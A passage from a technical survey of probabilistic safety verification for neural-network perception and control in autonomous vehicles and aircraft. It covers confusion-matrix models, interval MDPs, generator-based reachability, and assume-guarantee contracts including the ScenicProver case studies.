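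Pooling has a different effect here than in the braking example. The two heading accuracies average to the overall figure of 70% if about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of trips took place entirely in the dark and the rest entirely in bright light, roughly 33% would fail, close to the pooled value of 30.7%. Dark trips fail so often within 40 steps that longer spells of darkness add little to the average failure rate. The pooled model does not show that the airplane is about ten times safer than average in bright light. An operator could use that information, for example by restricting the system to daytime.

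For bright scenarios alone, the acceleration rule works with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, it needs $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives bounds of 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. The bound for two is lower than the 0.551 in the table because the rule's starting condition excludes the table's worst case, in which 10% of airplanes begin in the most dangerous state.

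### Results for the F1Tenth car

The second case study is a simplified simulation of F1Tenth, a competition for autonomous model race cars. The conditions are track segments (left turns, right turns and straights) instead of lighting. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from 21 lidar distances. The car fails if it hits a wall or needs more than 30 steps for a segment.

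| Track segments | Centred and straight | Right of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.203 |

As before, at least 90% of the cars start as described in the column heading. A single left turn after a right turn and two straights is riskier than four left turns from a good start, presumably because the earlier segments leave the car badly positioned for the left turn. The matrix $A$ captures this effect because it carries the car's position from one segment to the next, whereas testing each segment from a fixed start would miss it.

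Under the acceleration rule, the error probability on straights is provably zero for any number of segments. For right turns and straights in any order, $\epsilon$ must be 0.13, so the bound for four segments is 0.43, far above the 0.069 for four right turns. Including left turns raises $\epsilon$ to 0.74, and the bound is then of no practical use. Watson and colleagues say their computed probabilities should be "taken with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract, and recommend the rules mainly for finding trends.

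The method succeeds more clearly on speed. Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for F1Tenth, after which all the forward analyses together took less than 0.2 seconds. PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios, and it has to start over for every new sequence.

### Independence within a scenario

Within each scenario, the perception model still draws a new error at every step. Watson and colleagues assume that the lighting and the discrete state fully determine the distribution of the network's estimates. A skid mark that misleads the network over several steps in bright light would violate this assumption. In the F1Tenth study, the assumption holds for the test data because each simulated lidar reading comes from a new random position near the centre of its grid cell.

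In the braking example, suppose a cause that the model leaves out splits the glare drives in half, with a miss rate of 0.04 on one half and 0.80 on the other. The average miss rate under glare is still 0.42, but the overall collision probability is 0.051, more than three times the 0.0148 from the model with a single glare condition.

The scenarios also let conditions change only between 20-step blocks. The acceleration rule covers any order of these blocks, but not a cloud that arrives halfway through one. Shorter blocks would allow for that, but they would require applying the rule more often and would give a looser bound.

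Engineers can split the conditions further, but each split leaves less data for each model. Salay and colleagues treated crowded scenes as a separate condition and had only 67 test frames for them. The measured miss rate was 4.5%, slightly lower than the 5.2% in other scenes, but the upper limit rose to 11%. As a result, crowded scenes contributed 89% of the combined bound, although they made up only 3.5% of the data.

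## Models computed from the network's weights instead of test data

An engineer can model a network with only a few inputs without using test images. The network's weights determine its output for every input, so the engineer can calculate which outputs are possible anywhere in a region of states and build the probabilistic model from the result. This suits neural controllers, which often take only a few numbers as input, such as an angle and a speed. Because the calculation covers every state in the region, the model needs no confidence level for the network.

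### Bounding a network over a region

Suppose a small network decides whether a car pushes left or right. Its input $x$ is the car's position within a bin, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the car pushes left when the following value is positive:

$$d(x) = 0.3 - \max(x,0) - \max(-x,0).$$

Each maximum is one neuron of the common ReLU type. To bound $d$ over a region, bound each neuron and then combine the bounds. Over the whole bin, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $d$ lies between −1.7 and 0.3. The true range is −0.7 to 0.3, since the two neurons are never both 1. The computed range can be too wide but never too narrow. If it contains both signs, the action is undecided and the region has to be split:

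| Region | Computed range of $d$ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.7 to 0.3 | undecided |
| 0 to 1 | −0.7 to 0.3 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.7 to −0.2 | right |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.3 | left |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.05 | undecided |

Further splits narrow the undecided region around the true boundary at 0.3. If any of it remains when the splitting stops, a conservative model has to allow both actions there.

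*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) builds a full safety analysis on this kind of search, with tighter bounds for the neurons. The controllers learned by trial and error to balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The equations of motion are known, and the only randomness is a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. The algorithm starts with a box of initial states and splits it into parts, each with a single action. For each part, it computes a box that encloses all the next states, and it repeats the splitting and enclosing up to the time horizon. The result is an ordinary MDP whose nondeterministic choice is which part of the box contains the true state. Probability intervals are unnecessary because all states in a part share the same action and therefore the same fault probability.

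The maximum failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the real controller's failure probability, and splitting the initial boxes into smaller ones lowers the bound. For the pendulum, this refinement found new starting regions with a bound of zero. Even with a horizon of only seven steps, the model had about 160,000 states before refinement and 225,000 after. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

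### Policies that choose at random

Some learned policies give each action a probability, which changes gradually from state to state. No split makes such a probability constant, so Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an interval MDP. The network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For every region, a mixed-integer linear program, which represents each neuron's on-off behaviour exactly, finds the lowest score $l_i$ and the highest score $u_i$ of each action $i$. The probability of action $j$ then satisfies

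$$\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{u_i}} \;\le\; \Pr(j) \;\le\; \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{l_i}}.$$

(The paper prints $1-l_i$ in place of $l_i$ in the upper bound, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose the score for "accelerate" runs from 0 to 1 in some region and the score for "brake" from 1 to 2. The formula then gives a probability of accelerating between 0.12 and 0.50. If the two scores rise together, so that "brake" is always 1 higher, the true probability is 0.27 throughout the region. The computed interval is wider because the formula bounds each score separately. Halving the region halves the range of both scores, and the computed interval shrinks to 0.18–0.38.

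The algorithm splits regions until no interval is wider than a chosen limit $\phi$. To decide where to cut, it samples 1,000 states and looks for the line that best separates those with high probabilities from those with low ones. Cuts can follow only a fixed set of directions. With two variables, horizontal and vertical cuts give rectangles, and adding diagonal cuts gives octagons.

In one benchmark, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy accelerates or brakes by 1 metre per second squared, and a failure means that the follower reaches the car in front. These are some of the upper bounds on the failure probability over seven steps:

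| Shape of regions | Limit $\phi$ | Merging | Model states | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

"Merging" saves time by replacing a region with a larger one that already contains it. All five rows describe the same network and the same car, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.031 comes entirely from the approximation. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous.

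A low bound may also cover too little time to show that the system is safe. In one starting state, the gap is 3 metres and the follower is 4 metres per second faster than the car in front. Even with constant braking, the follower would need a gap of 8 metres to match speeds, so it hits the car in front after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 0.031 can hold for this start only if the seven steps end before the crash, in which case it covers less than a second of driving.

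Most of the horizons in the study are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. They proved that a bouncing-ball controller never fails within 20 steps, but for a pendulum with three actions they reached only six steps, with a bound of 0.057 on the probability of failure. Building the model took much longer than solving it.

### Ten days for a collision-avoidance system

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied a larger problem, aircraft collision avoidance. They analysed networks loosely based on ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots when to climb or descend. Each network takes four inputs (relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are horizontally close) and chooses among nine advisories. There is one network for each previous advisory,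 and each has five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

A verification tool finds the set $A_c$ of advisories that the network can give anywhere in a cell $c$. The failure probability for the cell is then at most

$$V(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} V(c'),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th combination of accelerations by the two aircraft, and $C_i$ contains the cells they could reach with those accelerations. The outer maximum assumes the worst advisory possible in the cell, and the inner one assumes the worst next cell.

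Both maxima inflate the result, the inner one far more. In a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the other aircraft, splitting cells only by advisory gave a bound of 1, which contains no information. Katz and colleagues then also split cells whose possible successors had very different failure probabilities:

| Largest difference allowed between successors | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
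| no limit | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |

For the full system, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605 from any state in the model 40 seconds before the aircraft come horizontally close. The calculation didn't sample the network and took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound still depends on an assumed model of the pilot, who accelerates against an active advisory 20% of the time. If real pilots respond worse than that, the bound doesn't apply.

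### Why checking the corners is not enough

Evaluating the network at the corners of a cell is much faster than bounding it over the whole cell, so Katz and colleagues check the corners first. If the advisories there differ, the cell allows more than one, and the algorithm splits it without calling the verification tool. If they agree, the tool still has to check the interior, so the guarantee still holds. Checking corners first reduced the time for the initial partition of the full system from 2,500 to 656 seconds.

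The mountain-car study in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* evaluates the controller at the corners and nowhere else. As the car gains momentum to climb out of a valley, one network estimates its position from images, and another, the policy, chooses to push left, push right or do nothing. For each combination of a state bin and an error bin, the algorithm runs the policy and the dynamics at the corners and takes the smallest and largest changes as limits for the whole bin. (The printed algorithm also gives these changes the wrong sign, presumably another misprint.)

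The two-neuron network from the beginning of this section shows how checking only a bin's corners can fail. It pushes right at both ends of the bin but left in the middle 30%, so a corner check would find only "right". The interval calculation flagged the bin as undecided at once.

In the mountain car, such a pocket could remove a possible transition from the model. In the standard version of this benchmark, a push changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, and gravity has almost no effect at the bottom of the valley. At that point, a push to the right keeps the velocity in the same bin or moves it up to the next one, while a push to the left can drop it to the bin below. When the network outputs "right" at all corners, the model leaves out that lower bin. For a car already rolling to the right, this omits a loss of momentum and makes the model too optimistic.

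Evaluating the corners is enough for a function that only rises or only falls in each of its inputs. Steering equations often have this property over the relevant range, but training a policy network does not ensure it.

The paper reports that its model covered 100% of the real system's sampled trajectories. It also compared the transitions out of each state in the model with those of the real system, and found a Jaccard similarity (shared transitions divided by all transitions found in either) of about 0.2. If the model contains all the real transitions, it has about five times as many as the real system used. Some of the extra transitions are probably real ones that the corner check missed.

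This is good evidence that the problem is rare in this example, but it isn't proof. Even 1,000 independent trajectories without an exception would show, at 95% confidence, only that less than about 0.3% of trajectories leave the model. From one favourable starting state, the model guarantees that the car reaches its goal with probability 0.9991. This allows a failure probability of 0.09%, which is smaller than the 0.3% that such a test could miss.

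The repair is straightforward because the policy has only two inputs, estimated position and velocity. A verification tool could return every action the policy can take in each bin, as in the collision-avoidance study. The intervals for the vision network would still come from test images, so the model would combine computed and measured parts.

### Neuro-symbolic games

Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford has studied systems in which the network's regions can be computed exactly. In the group's neuro-symbolic games, each player has a network that maps the continuous state of the environment to one of finitely many percepts, such as "near" and "far", and the player chooses actions based on the percept. With ReLU neurons, the states that produce a given percept form a finite collection of polyhedra. For the two-neuron network, the boundaries are at −0.3 and 0.3. An algorithm can then work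 backwards over these regions, as value iteration does over single states, to look for strategies for players with opposing aims.

In such a model, a perception error is a fixed property of a state. A car that stops where its network is wrong gets the same wrong percept at every step, so the model doesn't need the assumption that errors are independent over time. But these networks take the state itself as input rather than camera images.

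### Replacing the camera with a generator

Splitting the input space into regions is infeasible for a network that takes images as input, because there would be far too many regions, and most would contain no image that a camera could take.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a second network to generate the images. Its inputs are the airplane's position and heading on a runway and two numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting this generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs, whose outputs existing tools can bound.

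They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands for each cell. They proved that an airplane starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the airplane reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. These results contain no probabilities, because the analysis allows every value of the latent variables at every step.

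The confusion-matrix model of TaxiNet, in which the airplane is certain to fail eventually, seems to contradict this, but the two studies use different networks and images. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, all shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels, and left other weather and times of day to future work.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, they computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. Extreme latent values often produced flawed images, so they narrowed the range of both latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removes 36% of the possible combinations. This did little harm according to their distance measure, but a small difference in pixels can still change a network's output.

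#### Tighter bounds for the combined network

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced much of this method's imprecision to the way it separates the state from the command. Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 metres from the line, and its controller halves the distance at each step. The next position is between 0 and 0.5. If the analysis keeps only separate ranges for the position (0 to 1) and the movement (−0.5 to 0), adding them gives a range from −0.5 to 1, three times as wide. The error then grows with every step.

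Cai and colleagues add the equations of motion to the network as another layer and chain several time steps into one large network, which preserves the connection between position and command. On the taxiing system, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system with larger images, the older method could not prove any state safe, while theirs proved some safe but left 38% of the states undecided.

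#### Latent variables with or without a physical meaning

The latent variables are another source of imprecision. Because they have no physical meaning, nobody can say which values correspond to real conditions, so the analysis has to allow a wide range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them, so that each state produces exactly one image, and trains the generator so that the controller reacts to its images as it does to real ones. Across four simulated systems, the computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generator. With a better rule for splitting regions, the share of starting states left undecided for a pole on a cart fell from 21.88% to 8.18%.

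This precision limits the proof to a single set of conditions, because a generator with one image per state leaves out glare, rain and dirt. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but use latent variables that are physical quantities, such as the lighting. The range of each variable then describes a range of real conditions, which an engineer can write into the assumption of a contract. Their analysis decided all the states of the braking benchmark from Cai and colleagues with the original generator. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it decided more than 80% of the states with the new generator. Both figures include regions where the analysis found a crash.

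Akinwande and colleagues let the conditions vary freely within their ranges from one step to the next. The conditions can also stay constant, so the analysis covers a low sun that lasts for the whole approach without assuming that errors are independent. However, a starting state counts as unsafe if even one rare sequence of conditions leads to a crash. Calculating a failure probability would require a distribution over the conditions, including how long they last.

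The similarity between generated and real images also doesn't measure how often the proof fails to apply. An engineer could measure this by checking, on new camera images, whether the controller's command lies within the range computed for the state in each image. If it does for all of 3,000 independent images, the rate of exceptions is below about 0.001 at 95% confidence, for states and conditions like those in the test. This again requires test data and a confidence level, but for one number instead of a table of error rates.

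## How error probabilities combine across components and over time

The classical assume-guarantee rule gives no result for the three-frame braking car, because the network sometimes breaks the assumption. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, solved this problem by attaching a probability to the assumption. Their rule, which they extended in *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (2013), is

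$$\frac{M_1 \models [\varphi_A]_{\ge p_A} \qquad \langle [\varphi_A]_{\ge p_A} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle [\varphi_G]_{\ge p_G} \rangle}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models [\varphi_G]_{\ge p_G}}$$

where $[\varphi_A]_{\ge p_A}$ means that $\varphi_A$ holds with probability at least $p_A$ under every scheduler. In the basic version, $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_G$ are safety properties, whose violation a finite automaton can detect at a definite moment. An assumption can also combine several such statements, each with its own probability.

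For the car, $\varphi_A$ is "the network never misses all three frames" and $p_A$ is 0.999. The car stops whenever $\varphi_A$ holds, so the rule gives a collision probability of at most 0.001.

### Why the second premise has two objectives

In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a sensor that detects a fault should send a device a warning and then a shutdown signal. The sensor skips the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, but without one it fails with probability 0.1. The system therefore fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

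To obtain this figure from the parts, take as the assumption that the warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8. The sensor satisfies it. The device's own model does not determine which signal arrives first, so the order is a nondeterministic choice. If a scheduler sends the warning first with probability $y$, then

$$\Pr(\varphi_A) = y, \qquad \Pr(\varphi_G) = 0.9 + 0.1\,y.$$

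An ordinary worst-case analysis would choose the scheduler with $y = 0$ and return 0.9, but that scheduler breaks the assumption. The worst scheduler with $y \ge 0.8$ gives 0.98.

The checker thus has to track two probabilities under the same scheduler, which makes this a multi-objective problem. It searches for a scheduler that satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee, and the premise holds if none exists. The worst permitted scheduler may have to choose at random, as it does here with $y = 0.8$. A linear program solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of $M_2$ and the automata. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) that linear programming limits the size of the systems that can be analysed, and they developed an alternative based on value iteration.

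The same formula turns a system requirement into a component requirement. If the system has to succeed with probability 0.97, $y$ must be at least 0.7, so the sensor may skip up to 30% of its warnings.

### Speed against precision

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the rule with checking the whole model in PRISM. In one case study, three processes in a network toss coins to agree on a value, and an error means they have not agreed after a given number of rounds. In the other, a new device uses the Zeroconf protocol to choose a network address, sending several probe messages before it settles on one. An error means the chosen address is already in use.

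| System | States in whole model | Whole model | By components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 3 rounds | 1.4 million | 0.229 in 3,589 s | 0.229 in 24 s |
| Agreement, 4 rounds | 150 million | 0.0525 in 20,372 s | 0.0525 in 200 s |
| Agreement, 4 rounds, longer coin protocol | 2.0 billion | out of memory | 0.0006 in 243 s |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes | 91,041 | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ in 7 s | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ in 3 s |
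| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | $9.5 \times 10^{-10}$ in 142 s | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ in 32 s |

For the agreement algorithm, the bound on the error probability matched the exact value wherever PRISM could compute both. For Zeroconf with eight probes, the bound was about 9,500 times too high. If the requirement were at most one error in a million, the whole-model analysis would show that Zeroconf meets it, but the component analysis would not.

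The analysis of $M_2$ loses precision because it uses nothing about $M_1$ except the assumption, and the loss depends heavily on how the assumption is worded. Suppose the braking engineers replace "never misses all three frames" with three separate statements, each limiting the miss rate in one frame to 0.1. A scheduler can satisfy all three by placing the misses in the same 10% of approaches. The collision bound then rises from 0.001 to 0.1, which is the correct worst case given only the three separate rates.

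The rule is useful for perception models when developers retrain the network. They have to check the first premise again, but the result for the controller and the vehicle remains valid if the new network meets the same assumption. Speed is rarely the main reason to use the rule here, because perception models are usually small tables.

In a closed loop, that first premise is hard to satisfy because it must hold whatever the vehicle does. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also prove a circular rule that helps. One first proves a property of the vehicle that needs no assumption, such as a speed limit, then uses it to verify perception, and then uses the perception result to verify the vehicle's safety.

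### Learning the assumption automatically

Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote their assumptions by hand. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, by Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, automates this step with a method based on L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton through queries about it. The model checker answers the queries, and its results are used to refine the assumption.

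The method may never finish. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, note that its underlying rule is incomplete, so a true property may have no assumption of the required form that proves it. In their own method, the assumption is a small probabilistic system that must be able to match every step of $M_1$. This makes the rule complete, like the classical one, and one version of their learning algorithm always terminates. Feng, Han and colleagues, in *Learning-based Compositional Verification for Synchronous Probabilistic Systems*, developed a related method for Markov chains, but its central check is not guaranteed to finish. According to Feng's thesis, such methods can find small assumptions but may require heavy computation or even be undecidable.

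All these learners need a model of $M_1$ that a program can analyse. For a camera with a neural network, that model would be the confusion-matrix model, and the learned assumption would be no more reliable than the test data used to build the matrix.

### When tests support a premise

Suppose the engineers directly test the statement that the network never misses all three frames. To show with 95% confidence that it holds with probability at least 0.999, they need 2,995 independent approaches without a triple miss. The rule then gives a collision probability of at most 0.001, also with 95% confidence.

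As with probability intervals, the two numbers have to stay separate, because misleading test data would make the bound wrong for every car in the fleet.

With several tested components, both the combined failure bound and the confidence in it get worse. If ten components each have a bound with 95% confidence from separate data, the probability that all ten bounds are correct is only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs about 99.5%. If no failures occur in testing, this takes 77% more runs per component for the same bound, while reducing the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many runs.

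### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this bookkeeping for systems with learned components. The user describes the system's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random driving and flying scenes, and divides the system into components with defined inputs and outputs.

Each of its contracts gives the probability that a complete, finite run satisfies "$A$ implies $G$", where $A$ is the assumption and $G$ is the guarantee. Runs in which the assumption fails therefore count as successes. A typical guarantee is that the distance estimate stays within 0.1 metres of the true distance throughout the run.

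The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the user supplies | Probability used in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | a number of simulated runs, fixed in advance | one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit |
| Proof | a proof for the proof checker Lean 4 | 1 if Lean accepts it, otherwise 0 |
| Assumption | a stated probability and confidence level | the stated values |

Lean proofs about a component's code are possible only for simple code without loops, so claims about a neural network must rest on tests or a stated assumption.

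#### The rule for two contracts

Composing two contracts yields a contract for the connected components. According to the standard definition, given for example in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), the guarantee of the combined contract is

$$(G_1 \lor \neg A_1) \land (G_2 \lor \neg A_2).$$

Its assumption is that $A_1$ and $A_2$ both hold, or that one of the components has broken its own contract. A run therefore satisfies the combined contract exactly when it satisfies both of the original ones. If these hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, the union bound gives

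$$\Pr(\text{both hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - (1-p_1) - (1-p_2) \;=\; p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

The confidence level is $c_1 c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the levels for the two bounds.

The failures may depend on each other in any way, because the calculation adds their probabilities. The result still holds if, for example, heavy rain both blinds a camera and lengthens the braking distance. The evidence for these probabilities must be independent, however, because the calculation multiplies the confidence levels. The camera and the brakes therefore need separate tests, so that a lucky sample for one does not change the chance of a lucky sample for the other.

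ScenicProver can use the same simulated runs as evidence for several contracts, which would violate the independence needed to multiply their confidence levels. Applying the union bound to the confidence levels as well avoids this problem and gives $c_1 + c_2 - 1$. At 99.9% each, the result is 99.8% instead of 99.8001%, a negligible difference.

#### The weak merge

Engineers often know that a component works well in some conditions and have doubts about the rest. The weak merge, an operator that Vin and colleagues introduce, combines one contract for each set of conditions. Its assumption is "$A_1$ or $A_2$" and its guarantee is "$G_1$ or $G_2$". If $A_1$ holds in a share $q$ of all runs, and the second contract has been tested on the remainder, then

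$$\Pr(\text{merged contract holds}) \;\ge\; p_1\,q + p_2\,(1-q).$$

Suppose a proof covers 35% of runs and tests on the rest give a lower bound of 0.93. The combined bound is $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.93 \approx 0.95$, whereas the rule for two contracts would give only 0.93.

Since $q$ is rarely known exactly, ScenicProver draws random starting scenes. If a scene is enough to establish that the proved contract applies, for example because the weather is clear, ScenicProver counts a success without running the simulation. It simulates the other scenes and computes a single lower limit from the total. The merged guarantee "$G_1$ or $G_2$" is weaker than either guarantee unless the two are the same, as in both case studies.

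### The braking study

A simulated car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Hypothetical manufacturers' specifications guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. Its simulated reading is the true distance plus random noise, so the study contains no images and no neural network.

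The median of three numbers lies between any two of them. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true value, so is the median of the three sensor readings, however wrong the camera is. A Lean proof uses this fact to establish a contract for wide cars in clear weather, which make up about 35% of scenes, and the tool runs all its simulations on the remaining scenes.

Another Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too small. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as intended with probability 0.99, at 99.9% confidence. After eight hours of simulation, the results were:

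| | Without the sensor guarantees | With the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed probability for braking | 99% | 99% |
| Lower limit for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows follow from the rule, since $0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459$ and $0.999 \times 0.999 = 0.998$. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. This comparison measures what the sensor guarantees add. Although they describe the baseline as testing the system as a monolith, its printed output shows that it tested only the perception system and used the same proof for the controller and the same assumption for the brakes.

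The test counts in the paper's appendix cast doubt on those guarantees. In the baseline, which simulated all conditions, 220 of 3,594 usable runs (6.1%) violated the distance contract. With the sensor guarantees, the tool simulated only the difficult conditions, and 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%) violated it. If perception never failed in the easy conditions, the baseline should have produced about 128 violations. The excess is too large to be chance, and it implies that perception failed in roughly 7% of the easy scenes, whereas the second analysis counted every easy scene as a success.

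The simulated sensors may not meet their assumed specifications, or the two sets of runs may differ in a way the paper does not describe. If the sensors do not meet their specifications, 94.59% is not a valid lower bound for this simulator, and 91.55% is the safer figure. The Lean proofs would still be correct, because they show only what follows if the specifications hold.

### The drone study

The second case study uses a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. It has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer when it is far from either. The drone has two position estimates, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues again assume contracts for both sensors under rated conditions (good satellite reception and a horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second). They also assume that the drone follows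 its commands closely enough in moderate wind.

From these assumptions, Lean proofs establish the safety of the whole drone in 53% of scenes. The tool simulated the drone in the others.

| After eight hours | Testing the whole drone | With proofs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,980 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 |
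| Lower limit at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Since no run failed, the limits depend only on the number of scenes. With $n$ successes out of $n$, the lower limit on the success probability is $0.001^{1/n}$, so more than doubling $n$ reduces the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.39% to 0.19%. The baseline tests the whole system, and its lack of failures is consistent with the assumptions, unlike the counts in the braking study.

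The gain is still sensitive to small errors in the assumptions. Suppose each of the three assumed contracts fails in one flight in 1,000 under rated conditions. The limit then drops by up to $0.53 \times 0.003$, or 0.16 percentage points, to 99.65%, which is barely better than testing alone.

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took considerable time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, wrote the proofs for the drone study in a few minutes, although the two studies are similarly complex. Using an AI tool does not weaken the argument, because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks every proof. The weak point in both studies is that people still have to judge whether the contracts describe the sensors and the wind correctly.

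### Two sensors in fog

Strong wind is a shared cause of failure for the drone's sensors and motors, because it both disturbs the position estimates and pushes the drone off course. Shared causes matter most when a system relies on one sensor to make up for the failure of another.

Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses an obstacle in 5% of approaches. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss it in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of approaches. Now suppose that 10% of approaches take place in fog, where each sensor has a miss rate of 0.41, and that the rate in clear air is 0.01. The average is still $0.1 \times 0.41 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, but the probability that both miss is

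$$0.1 \times 0.41^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0169,$$

almost seven times the product. The effect is different in a system that needs both sensors to work:

| The system fails if | Assuming independence | With fog | Bound without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| both sensors miss | 0.0025 | 0.0169 | 0.05 |
| either sensor misses | 0.0975 | 0.0831 | 0.10 |

The union bound in the last row is close to the true value, and fog slightly reduces the risk because it makes the two sensors fail together. ScenicProver's rule for two contracts covers this case, in which every component has to work. For a backup sensor, the valid bound is the smaller of the two miss rates. That bound ignores the benefit of the second sensor, which in this example reduces the risk to a third.

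Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a rule that multiplies failure probabilities, but it applies only to components that have no actions in common. It therefore does not apply if the model includes fog as an event that affects both sensors. Leaving fog out of the model makes the rule applicable, but the result is then valid only when there is no fog.

One remedy is to treat fog as a separate condition, as in the calculation above, but this still assumes that the sensors fail independently within fog. Another is to test the pair as a single component and count the approaches in which both miss. This does not assume independence, but it takes far more data. Showing with 95% confidence that each sensor's miss rate is at most 0.05 takes 59 approaches per sensor without a miss, while showing that the pair's joint miss rate is at most 0.0025 takes 1,197 approaches without a joint miss. Multiplying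 the separate rates would avoid about nine tenths of the testing, but only by assuming that the sensors fail independently instead of testing whether they do.

### Errors over many steps

A perception model that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about a long run. Suppose that in every state, and after every possible history, the model's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most $e$. More precisely, no set of next states has probabilities that differ by more than $e$. Then, for failure within $N$ steps,

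$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{failure})\bigr| \;\le\; 1 - (1-e)^N.$$

We can compare the real system and the model by running both from the same state with the same random numbers. Suppose the model's miss rate is 0.10 and the real network's is 0.11. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the model misses if it is below 0.10 and the real network misses if it is below 0.11. The two differ only if the number falls between 0.10 and 0.11, which has probability 0.01. For any two distributions that differ by at most $e$, a joint draw of this kind makes the outcomes agree with probability at least $1-e$.

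As long as the two runs agree, they are in the same state, so the argument applies again at the next step. They agree for all $N$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^N$. If they do, either both fail or neither does, so only runs that disagree at some step can change the failure probability.

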